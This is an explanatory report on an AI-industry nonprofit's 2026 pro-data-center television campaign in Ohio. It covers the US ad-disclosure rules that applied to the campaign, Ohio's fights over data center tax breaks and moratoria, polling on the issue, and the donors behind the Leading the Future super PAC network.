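# The Pro-Data-Center Television Campaign in Ohio's 2026 Election

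## The event, and how US political ads are classified

In September and October 2026, Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the artificial intelligence industry's agenda, bought at least $2.54 million of television advertising in Ohio. The ads ran on at least 16 stations between September 7 and October 21 and promoted data centers as good for the state. In one, the group credited data centers with more than $40 billion of investment and over 95,000 jobs in Ohio, and told viewers that the future "won't be built by politicians or special interests." None of the ads named a candidate or asked for a vote. Two reporters at DeSmog, a news site that covers climate and the energy industry, found the purchases in broadcasters' records and published the total on November 2 in *Revealed* (Donnelly and Takver, 2026). Ohio voted the next day, after a Senate campaign in which data centers were one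 of the main issues.

A data center is a building full of computer servers. Companies have used them for decades to store files and host websites, but developers now build much larger ones for AI, and the largest can use as much electricity as a city. Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 data centers were operating in the United States in August 2026, and at least 3,000 more were proposed or in progress. It says neighbors object to the demand for power and water, the risk of higher utility bills, the size of the buildings, and how few people work in them. The Ohio ads addressed the last objection directly. In one spot, Build American AI said that where other people picture servers, it sees "electricians, engineers, manufacturers."

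Ohio's November 3 election included races for a US Senate seat and the governorship. JD Vance won the Senate seat in 2022 for a six-year term and gave it up in January 2025 to become vice president. Governor Mike DeWine appointed Jon Husted, a fellow Republican, to hold the seat until voters could elect someone for the last two years of the term. Husted ran to keep it and lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had already served three terms in the Senate. The governorship was open because Ohio limits governors to two consecutive terms and DeWine was finishing his second. Federal advertising rules apply to ads about Husted and Brown because the Senate is a federal office, while state law covers ads about the candidates for governor.

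### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that the AI industry's backers set up in 2025. The two organizations are subject to very different disclosure rules.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may take money from individuals, companies and unions, as *Types of nonconnected PACs* explains on behalf of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers federal campaign finance law. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its ads with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when two court decisions, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, made them possible. A super PAC must register with the FEC and report its donors and spending. The original source of the money can still stay hidden, for instance when the reported donor is an organization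 with undisclosed backers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named for a section of the tax code, is an advocacy group that pays no income tax. It too may accept unlimited donations, but it generally need not name its donors publicly, so critics call its spending "dark money." According to the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*, such groups may run ads for and against candidates and give to super PACs. However, election work cannot be their primary activity. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4). When it launched in October 2025, its organizers planned to run issue ads while Leading the Future spent on races, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. On August 31, 2026, a week before the Ohio ads began, the group announced a data center campaign in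 Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and said it was concentrating for now on issues rather than particular races, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can generally keep its donors anonymous, but it must file reports with the FEC if it airs either of two kinds of television ad, and in some circumstances it must also name some of its donors. Whether an ad is one of these kinds depends on a few words in its script.

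### One ad in three versions

The Build American AI spot, as aired, is an issue ad, meaning it concerns a public question and doesn't ask viewers to elect or defeat anyone. The FEC has no form for issue ads that name no federal candidate, so the group did not have to file a report with the agency. Both kinds of reportable ad require a "clearly identified" candidate. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines that phrase fairly broadly, to cover a name, a nickname, a photograph, a drawing, or an unambiguous reference such as "your Congressman." The spot's line about politicians and special interests doesn't refer to anyone in particular, so it doesn't meet that definition.

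Now add one sentence at the end: "Call Senator Husted and tell him to stand up for Ohio's data centers." The script still asks for no vote, and a lobbyist might call it ordinary pressure on a sitting senator. It has nevertheless become an electioneering communication. An ad falls into this category if it meets all of these conditions:

- it runs on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio;
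- it refers to a clearly identified federal candidate;
- it airs within 60 days before a general election, or 30 days before a primary;
- at least 50,000 people in the candidate's state or district can receive it.

The FEC uses a nearly identical case to train people who file reports. *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024) describes a fictional health care company that pays for a radio ad urging Floridians to call their two senators about a constitutional amendment. The ad is an electioneering communication because one of the senators is up for re-election in less than two weeks. The company's purpose doesn't affect the classification. The law firm Wiley likewise told its clients in *Countdown to the 2026 Midterm Election* (September 3, 2026) that the test looks only at the language within the "four corners" of the ad. If the Ohio adaimed at a senator had instead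 named the state's other senator, Bernie Moreno, who was not on the ballot in 2026, it would have been an issue ad.

Finally, if the added sentence were instead "Vote for Husted," the ad would be express advocacy and would count as an independent expenditure, meaning spending that openly urges a vote for or against a federal candidate without coordination with any campaign. Words like "vote for," "defeat" or "re-elect" are enough to make an ad express advocacy. An ad without them also qualifies if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat a named candidate, and here too the FEC treats the author's intent as irrelevant. If the group had made the ad at the Husted campaign's request, the cost would have been a contribution to that campaign, and federal law forbids corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, to make such contributions.

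The three versions create these duties for a nonprofit like Build American AI:

| Closing line | Category | Report to the FEC | Donors it must name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as aired) | Issue ad | None | None |
| "Call Senator Husted" | Electioneering communication | Form 9, within 24 hours of airing, once costs pass $10,000 in the year | Those who gave $1,000 or more to further such ads |
| "Vote for Husted" | Independent expenditure | Form 5, within 48 hours once spending reaches $10,000; in the last weeks, within 24 hours at $1,000; then again in a quarterly report | Those who gave more than $200 for political purposes, in the quarterly report only |

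The FEC's *Electioneering communications periods* lists the 2026 window as September 4 to November 3, and Build American AI's Ohio ads started on September 7. All of the ads ran when naming Husted or Brown would have triggered a report, so only their wording kept the campaign outside the FEC's rules.

### When donors' names come out

Suppose the "Call Senator Husted" version had opened the campaign on September 7. Form 9 would have been due on September 8. The FEC's *Electioneering communications* sets out what goes on it: who paid, who controlled the ad, which firms received the money and how much, which candidate the ad identified, and who donated. But the last item is narrower than it sounds. A corporation that pays from its general funds lists only people who gave in order to further electioneering communications. In the FEC's training example the company names a man who handed over $15,000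 specifically for the radio ad. Had he given the same sum for the company to use as it liked, his name would not have appeared. (A group can also pay from a separate account set up for these ads, in which case it lists everyone who put $1,000 or more into that account.)

If the ad had said "Vote for Husted," the first report would have come a day later, on September 9, and would not have named donors. FEC guidance from 2018 says the 48-hour and 24-hour reports need not list them. Donors who gave from July to September would have been named in the quarterly report due on October 15, and those who gave in October only in the year-end report due at the end of January 2027. Donors' names would therefore have become public later with the openly partisan ad than with the one that merely asked for a phone call. The switch to 24-hour reports also came late in the run. ISPolitical's *When Are the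 FEC Filing Deadlines?* gives the 24-hour reporting period as October 15 to November 1.

The disclosure rule for independent expenditures covers more donors than it used to because of a lawsuit that arose from Sherrod Brown's 2012 Senate race. Crossroads GPS, a conservative 501(c)(4), spent money to unseat Brown, and the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) complained that it had concealed who paid, according to IR Global's *Federal District Court Vacates FEC Independent Expenditure Donor Disclosure Rule*. The FEC's regulation at the time required a group to name only donors who had given to further the particular expenditure in the report, so donors could avoid being named by not earmarking their gifts. The commission split 3–3 on whether to investigate, CREW sued, and a district court struck down the regulation in 2018. An appeals court agreed in 2020,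 according to the FEC's summary of the case.

Groups now have to name donors who gave more than $200 "earmarked for political purposes," which the 2018 guidance ties to an intention to influence elections. Nobody has defined that phrase precisely. Inside Political Law's *FEC commissioners issue new guidance on donor disclosure* (2022) asked, for example, whether money for a get-out-the-vote drive would count. The guidance also covers only gifts received during the reporting period. Build American AI had about $50 million when it announced its campaign. Under the guidance's wording, a gift received before July would not have appeared in the October report, even if the group had told Ohioans to vote for Husted. I therefore expect that either reworded ad would have revealed at most some of the group's donors.

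Enforcement was also weak. The FEC needs four of its six members to take enforcement action, and by October 7 it had only two, CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported. Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service writes that campaign finance law stays in force without a quorum and that the commission can enforce it later, once it regains one. The Justice Department can prosecute crimes in the meantime. On December 1, a Senate committee sent two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). Confirming both would bring the commission back to four if the sitting members stay. A group that broke the reporting rules in September would have faced no FEC penalty before the election, but Build American AI's ads, as aired, did not require it to file an FEC report.

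### What the stations had to post

The Ohio purchases became public through a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and requires each station to keep an online public file that includes orders for political ads. Since 2002, the law has extended this requirement beyond candidates' own ads to any ad about a "political matter of national importance," which the FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* equates with issue ads. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC political advertising public file obligations* (2019) lists the statute's three examples: a legally qualified candidate, a federal election, and a national legislative issue of public importance.

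For each such order, the station posts whether it accepted the request, the price, the dates and times the ad aired, the class of airtime, and any candidate and every issue the ad mentions, according to the National Law Review. It also posts the buyer's name, a contact person, and a list of the buyer's chief executives or directors. Anyone can look up these records, which is how DeSmog could report a dollar figure for ads that appear in no FEC report. Each station's records are separate, so calculating a statewide total requires adding up many orders.

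Build American AI's orders appear in these files as "non-candidate issue ads." That is the name of a folder that the FCC created in every station's political file, as All Access' *Understanding the issues of issue* explains, and stations use it for buyers who are not candidates. The label is not a legal finding that the ads had nothing to do with the election. One Toledo station's 2024 folder of that name, visible in the FCC's *Political Files*, holds orders from the Senate Leadership Fund and WinSenate, super PACs that exist to elect Republican and Democratic senators respectively. An outside group's ad saying "Vote for Husted" could have gone into the same folder, so the Build American AI spots are issue ads because of their script, not because of where they were filed.

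A viewer in Toledo or Columbus could use the public file to find out that Build American AI had bought the airtime, what it paid the station, and who ran the organization, but the file has no entry for donors.

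## Ohio's data center boom and the opposition to it, to autumn 2026

Ohio had about 200 operating data centers at the end of 2025, and companies were planning or building around 100 more, according to an analysis cited in Axios' *Ohio's data center surge faces resistance* (2026). The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse* (2026) ranks Ohio fifth among states by number of data centers. The main builders are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that companies put roughly $37 billion into Ohio data centers in 2024 and 2025, a sum Governor DeWine called worthwhile.

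Developers look for large sites close to high-voltage power lines and fiber-optic cables. Central Ohio, where many of the state's data centers are located, has such sites, but so do other states. State and local officials added tax breaks to win the projects, according to Signal Ohio's *Ohio data center boom faces political resistance*, and the largest is a sales tax exemption.

### The sales tax exemption

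Without an exemption, a data center's owner owes Ohio's 5.75% sales tax, plus local sales taxes, on the servers it buys. Section 122.175 of the Ohio Revised Code, which dates from at least 2013, lets the state waive the tax on servers, cooling systems, power equipment and building materials. To qualify, the companies at a site must invest at least $100 million within three years. From the third year of the agreement, they must also pay at least $1.5 million a year in wages there, enough for 15 employees earning $100,000 each.

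A state board, the Ohio Tax Credit Authority, decides each application. Before approving one, it must find that the project will raise payroll, that the company can finish the project and keep it running, and that the exemption is "a major factor" in the decision to build. The board may then waive some or all of the tax for as long as it chooses.

Under DeWine's predecessor, John Kasich, the state signed 40-year tax-break deals with Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Signal Ohio (2026). The public radio station WYSU found in state contracts that the deals cover any data center the three companies build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2058 and 2056 respectively (*Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws*, 2026). Fifteen other companies also have agreements. The state's development director, Lydia Mihalik, said that the earliest deals waived 100% of the tax and that more recent ones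 waive 50% for 15 to 20 years, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. But Amazon, Google and Meta account for about three-quarters of Ohio's data center development, according to *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks*, an article on the Ohio House's website. A repeal that applied only to new agreements would therefore leave most of the industry's development unaffected.

Local governments give up property tax as well. New Albany, a Columbus suburb, has 17 data centers, and Signal Ohio found that each had a 15-year abatement of 65% to 100%.

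### AEP Ohio's pause and its data center tariff

The electric utility AEP Ohio, which has about 1.5 million customers, imposed the first serious check on the boom in March 2023, when it stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio. It expected them to add 30,000 megawatts of demand and wanted time to study the effect on the transmission system, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*. AEP, the parent company, later described the pause as protection for the grid and other customers while regulators considered new rules, but the pause began 14 months before AEP Ohio applied for those rules.

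If a utility builds lines and substations for a data center that never opens, or that uses much less power than its owner requested, other customers can end up paying for the unused equipment. In May 2024, AEP Ohio applied for a tariff, a set of rates and conditions, that would put more of this risk on data centers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and their trade association, the Data Center Coalition, backed one proposed settlement, while AEP Ohio backed a rival one with Walmart, the state's consumer advocate and the staff of the state utility regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO). PUCO chose AEP Ohio's version on July 9, 2025, and ordered the company to end its pause (PUCO, 2025).

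The tariff applies to new demand above 25 megawatts. A company that wants 100 megawatts for a new data center has to go through these steps:

1. It names a specific site and shows that it owns the land or has exclusive rights to it.
2. It requests a study of the connection and pays for it, at an estimated $10,000 to $100,000. AEP Ohio tries to finish in 45 days, or 60 if the regional transmission system needs upgrades.
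3. It signs its agreements within 60 days of receiving a service plan. If it later cancels, or delays by more than a year, it reimburses all of AEP Ohio's construction costs. A company that misses a deadline goes to the back of the line.
4. It posts collateral, unless it has both strong credit ratings and large cash reserves.
5. It takes up to four years to reach its full demand and then stays for at least eight more.
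6. Throughout the contract it pays a minimum charge, which can be as high as 85% of the capacity it reserved. At that rate, a data center that drew only 40 megawatts would still pay demand charges on 85. The previous minimum was 65%.

A company can leave early only after the fifth year at full demand, and then owes three years of minimum charges. The shortest permitted contract has exactly three years left at that point, so leaving costs as much as staying.

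The Data Center Coalition asked the commission to reconsider. It called the settlement "a knee-jerk, reactive response" that unlawfully singled out one line of business, and said AEP had never produced formal studies to back its claims, News From The States reported. The commission refused. *Big tech defends data centers before Ohio lawmakers* (Evans, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the large technology companies were telling lawmakers they would support a statewide version of the tariff. The existing tariff covers only AEP Ohio's territory, as a commissioner stressed to Utility Dive after the vote. Its minimum payments protect other customers from the cost of unused equipment but do not address the market price of electricity.

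### Local moratoria and the petition for a statewide limit

In September 2025, Jerome Township, outside Columbus, became the first Ohio community to impose a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data center projects. A trustee there told Signal Ohio that merely mentioning a data center was enough to fill a township meeting. By June 2026, nearly 20 communities had moratoria, nine of them in the Mahoning Valley in the northeast, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026).

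Some of the officials who voted for these bans didn't oppose data centers in principle. Butler County's commissioners stopped data center permits in the six townships whose zoning they control, and their president, T.C. Rogers, complained that developers couldn't answer basic questions. "It's almost like, 'Sign here and we'll work it out,'" Rogers said in WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026). Other communities have less power to object. Hamilton Township has little or no zoning that would apply to a data center, while in Preble County one needs several approvals from the planning commission, WYSU (2026) reported.

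Residents of the small city of Trenton tried to add a permanent ban on data centers to the city charter. They filed a petition in July 2026 with 336 valid signatures. The city council declined to put the question on the November ballot, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered a special election, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

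The statewide effort began in Brown and Adams counties, in rural southern Ohio. Volunteers there, organized as Conserve Ohio, proposed a constitutional amendment to prohibit new data centers with a peak load above 25 megawatts. The group considers this the line between a facility a community can manage and one that can use as much power as a small town. In Route Fifty's *Data center ban on the Ohio ballot?* (2026), Andrew Gula, a member of the petition committee, cited higher electric rates and the loss of farmland as reasons for the amendment, and said the state had to act "while the train is just leaving the station."

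The Ohio Ballot Board cleared the petition in early April. Conserve Ohio then had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures, equal to a tenth of all votes in the last governor's race, with a minimum number from each of at least 44 of the state's 88 counties. It had 76,626 signatures, about 18% of its goal, when it gave up on the 2026 ballot in June. It kept collecting and now aims for November 2027. The shortfall is weak evidence about public opinion, since an unpaid campaign had little time to collect so many signatures.

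Several groups criticized the industry but opposed an outright ban. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) quoted its energy director, Lindsey Short, who said that Ohio "should not slam the door on major technology investment" but that the frustration had real causes. *Ohio economists believe taxpayer-subsidized data centers a bad idea*, from the radio station WHK, reported on a survey of 14 Ohio economists. Most criticized the subsidies, but eight agreed that a statewide ban would cost more than it gained. The mayors' alliance wanted each community to decide for itself.

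### The fight in the legislature

In 2025, Ohio lawmakers put a repeal of the data center sales tax exemption into the state budget, but DeWine vetoed it, according to WVXU's *Following DeWine's veto, sales tax break for Ohio data centers survives* (2025). Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, began counting votes for an override in March 2026 but never found the 60 he needed in the House. When he began, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the signers of a letter asking him to stop. They argued that a repeal would create "tremendous uncertainty" for existing and potential projects, according to WYSO (2026). *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (2026), from the research group Policy Matters Ohio, argued the other side. It called the exemption wasteful but acknowledged that an override would not affect existing agreements.

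House Bill 646, the bill that came closest to passing, was originally much milder. The first version created a commission to study data centers' effects on farmland, noise, water, energy and national security, and the Ohio House (2026) passed it unanimously in March. Even supporters of the industry liked it. The Buckeye Institute's *HB 646 Will Help Build Public Confidence in Ohio's Data Center Economy* (2026) argued that if a leading state like Ohio restricted data centers, others would follow, and that China could then dominate autonomous weapons and manufacturing.

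In May lawmakers learned that the exemption was costing the state many times what officials had projected. DeWine told the Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests while a joint committee studied the industry. He still called data centers critical to a modern economy and credited the state's investment in data infrastructure with attracting other employers, according to Peak of Ohio's *Governor DeWine announces pause of data center tax exemption*. The state Chamber of Commerce and labor unions warned that even a pause could send projects to other states.

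The companies made their own case to the committee on June 4. Liz Schwab of Google said the company had contributed $21.8 billion in economic activity to Ohio, and cited a Chamber report's estimate that each dollar of incentives brings back $2.10 in other taxes. Amazon's representative testified that its Ohio data centers need water for cooling only 3% of the year. Daniel Brown of Microsoft said his company pays rates high enough to cover its costs. Senator Shane Wilkin, a Republican, asked how that could be enough. If 100 megawatts are available and a data center takes 50, he said, residents must compete for the rest, even if the company pays for everything it uses. Brown replied that Microsoft would pay its share of whatever it could control. He also promised that the company would no longer seek property tax abatements or use nondisclosure agreements, which had kept many projects hidden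 from residents. None of the other companies would give up abatements.

Five days later a Senate committee replaced the text of House Bill 646 with new rules for the industry. The main provisions were:

- **Sales tax:** New exemptions would fall from 100% to between 50% and 75%, with the higher rate for projects that used old industrial land or met conditions on their power supply, according to WYSU's *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours* (2026).
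- **Property tax:** Local abatements could not exceed 50%.
- **Electricity:** Data centers would have their own class of rates.
- **Water:** Sites would have to use closed-loop systems, which recirculate their water, and follow rules on use and discharge.
- **Secrecy:** Nondisclosure agreements would remain legal but could not override public records law, as WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* explained.

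Senate leaders pulled the bill shortly before 10 p.m. on June 10, at the last session scheduled before the election. Huffman said House Republicans wanted to eliminate the exemption for new projects and wouldn't vote merely to shrink it. *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal* (Trau, 2026) reports him saying that many of the companies were coming anyway under their old contracts. Democrats had called the bill better than nothing, though Senator Kent Smith pointed out that even a full repeal would leave 76% of the market untouched. The bill's electricity and water rules failed with it, and the law still allowed a 100% exemption.

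Democratic Representative Tristan Rader had introduced a simpler bill, House Bill 957, to forbid new exemptions after October 1, according to the Columbus Free Press' *Ohio lawmakers move to make DeWine's data center tax break halt permanent* (2026). The bill had not become law by election day either. Only DeWine's order was stopping new agreements, and WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) reported that in August he said it would last until he left office. That left the exemption's future to the next governor and legislature. The advocacy group Ohio Citizen Action expected House Bill 646 to return in the session after the election, according to its *Ohioans shouldn't foot the bill for data centers*.

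The industry lobbied heavily throughout. Signal Ohio counted at least 51 lobbyists for the Data Center Coalition and its members, including 19 for Google and 14 for Meta. Tobias and Zuckerman (2026) reported on October 15, in *Ohio data center legislation drew hordes of lobbyists*, that hundreds of lobbyists had been hired to influence data center legislation. The coalition also set up a nonprofit, Connected Ohio, which had bought a little over $10,000 of Facebook ads by the time of Signal Ohio's count.

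### OpenAI's campus in Pike County

On August 17, two months after the bill failed, OpenAI announced that it would lease a campus in Pike County, in southern Ohio. OpenAI (2026) expects the campus to have about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, 320 times the limit the petitioners had proposed. The site includes part of a former federal uranium enrichment plant.

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it becomes available. The first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the total, should be ready in 2028 and will mostly use AEP's existing infrastructure. The rest will need new power plants and transmission lines. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases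 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

Nvidia, whose chips will fill the campus, is guaranteeing up to $105 billion, less than half of the roughly $250 billion it had considered (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower than*). According to DataCenterNews's summary of Nvidia's description, the guarantee backs part of the lease and power commitments for about 4 gigawatts. It takes effect in stages from 2028 to 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

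OpenAI forecasts 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent ones. In its announcement, it also addresses most of the complaints that Ohioans had brought to the legislature. SB Energy is to pay the full cost of grid upgrades and new transmission lines for the campus, the cooling system will recirculate its water, and OpenAI will report every year on local hiring, water and energy. The two companies promise $80 million for community projects. OpenAI adds up to $84 million in credits for Ohio students to use Codex, its programming tool, so about half of the advertised "more than $160 million" in benefits is access to an OpenAI product. All of this depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing that the project did not yet have.

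### What the polls found

A year before the election, Ohioans were still fairly open to data centers. Ohio Northern University surveyed 1,638 adults in the state from October 7 to 13, 2025, and asked half of them about large computing centers called "data centers" and the other half about ones called "AI centers." According to the university's *October 2025 Northern Poll shows that Ohio voters support solar farms* (2025), respondents favored "data centers" by 10 points but opposed "AI centers" by 6, a 16-point difference due to the wording alone.

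Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found that 71% of respondents opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence," compared with 53% who opposed a nearby nuclear plant. In the Midwest, opposition to data centers reached 76%.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a change over time, because the center asked about local construction twice. Opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while views of AI itself barely changed. Heavy AI users opposed data centers about as often as people who never used AI. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed.

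These polls asked about building in the respondent's own area:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 US adults | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first survey | February–March | US adults | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second survey | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 US adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| Fox News | May 28–June 1 | 1,015 Ohio registered voters | 65% | 32% |
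| Bowling Green State University | September 1–10 | 1,000 likely Ohio voters | 75% | Not published in its summary |

The Fox News figures come from the Genesee Sun (2026), and the September ones from Bowling Green State University's *BGSU Poll* (2026). In the same spring, Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg 49%, but Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's. That share rose to 81% in Annenberg's second survey.

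In Bowling Green's September poll, likely Ohio voters were more opposed to data centers closer to home: 75% opposed them in their own community, 63% in Ohio generally, and 55% in the country as a whole. In the same poll, 78% favored a temporary ban, though the question described it as lasting "until more information can be gathered," which makes the ban easy to agree with. When the university polled again from September 29 to October 9, data centers had the worst net rating of any person or institution on its list, at minus 45, compared with minus 36 for billionaires.

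In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June, 33% agreed that building data centers quickly was mainly good and 64% disagreed, Volcovici and Lange reported.

Gallup also asked people for their reasons in an April web survey. Half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters were more united, with 55% mentioning jobs and 13% mentioning tax revenue. A poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found that only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data center, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

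Robert Alexander, a political scientist who helps run the Bowling Green poll, said such findings had led most politicians to change their public positions on data centers. Keith (2026) reported in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* that by early August both major candidates for governor were calling for some form of moratorium.

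## The groups and donors behind the ads, August 2025 to August 2026

Technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, the super PAC behind Build American AI, in late August 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the first backers: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. They announced $100 million for the super PAC. According to Fortune (2025), the network planned to support friendly Republicans and Democrats in federal and state races and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

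The network's main goal was a single federal AI law that would override state laws. The industry argues that it can't develop AI quickly if every state writes its own rules. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, calls the network's phrase "national regulatory framework for AI" a euphemism for blocking state laws. Two attempts to limit those laws failed in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties objected. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the network has never given concrete details of the national standard it wants. Build American AI drafted a letter for supporters to send to legislators, asking them to "clear away unnecessary regulations." This suggests a light federal law, but there is no proposed text to confirm it.

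### The Democratic and Republican affiliates

Leading the Future raises most of the money and leaves the campaigning to two affiliated super PACs. Think Big works in Democratic races, and American Mission works in Republican ones. Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures of its own by June 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It gave each affiliate $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each received another $10 million in the second quarter. An ad must name the group that paid for it, so Democratic primary voters see the name Think Big, even though the same donors also finance the Republican affiliate.

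The network copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group of super PACs. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Fairshake, runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, who previously worked on Meta's ad campaigns against TikTok. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* describes how Fairshake succeeded in almost all its 2024 races and probably persuaded other politicians to go easy on crypto for fear of becoming its next target.

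Leading the Future tried something similar with Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws and was running for Congress. Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June. *Leading the Future*, a profile in Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political money, puts the network's total spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half went to supporting Republicans, 28% to supporting Democrats, and the rest to opposing Bores, the only candidate the network reported spending against.

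A congressional primary in Texas was more typical. American Mission spent about $372,000 there on an ad for Chris Gober, the former chief lawyer of Elon Musk's super PAC. Gober won the nomination, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The network became more cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the AI super PACs' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in hand across its network, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, which was in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

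### Who gave, and how much

Five donors account for the full $75.1 million in gifts that Citation Needed counts for Leading the Future in the 2026 election cycle:

| Donor | Total | Dates of gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and again on February 11, 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and again on February 11, 2026 |
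| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | August 22, 2025 |

OpenAI itself is not on the list, and neither are Conway and Lonsdale. Conway instead gave $500,000 to the affiliate Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission, also an affiliate.

Donnelly and Takver give a much higher total for the super PAC, about $125.79 million by October 29, 2026, which they took from the FEC's online list of receipts. About $50 million of the difference appears to be Andreessen Horowitz's money counted twice. The firm's company A16Z Capital Management made a single $25 million payment in August 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists that payment and then, on separate lines, attributes half of it to each founder. The super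 PAC's own total for the year, $50.1 million in contributions, includes the payment only once. If the February gifts are listed the same way, adding up every line produces $50 million from the firm and another $50 million from its founders. The remaining $700,000 or so is probably mostly bank interest.

Citation Needed lists the $50 million as money from the venture capital firm, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the same money as four donations by individuals and notes that they did not come from the firm. The second $25 million was public by April, when Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported it.

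In January 2026, the Leading the Future network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to NOTUS, that total covered Leading the Future, its affiliates and its nonprofits. The three super PACs had reported only about $51 million in outside money to the FEC for the period. The other $74 million doesn't appear in any FEC filing and could be donations to nonprofits, pledges that donors had not yet paid, or both.

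The super PAC's running costs were small at first. In 2025 it spent about $539,000 on consultants, lawyers, polling and similar services, including $27,440 for the law firm Wiley. Later payments were harder to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says violates FEC disclosure rules.

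### Build American AI's first campaigns

When Build American AI launched in October 2025, its organizers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Axios reported that the ads would promote federal regulation of AI, and that the group seemed ready to attack politicians who wanted states to regulate AI. Moffatt and Vlasto promised to "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups." One early ad said that "Congress must act now," and others asked viewers to help the industry "beat China."

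The executive director, Nathan Leamer, is a former vice president at Targeted Victory, a Republican digital advertising firm, and has advised former FCC chairman Ajit Pai. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, also describes Leamer as a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a nonprofit that another watchdog has tied to the Koch political network. In December 2025, Build American AI welcomed President Trump's executive order calling for a federal framework that would override state AI laws.

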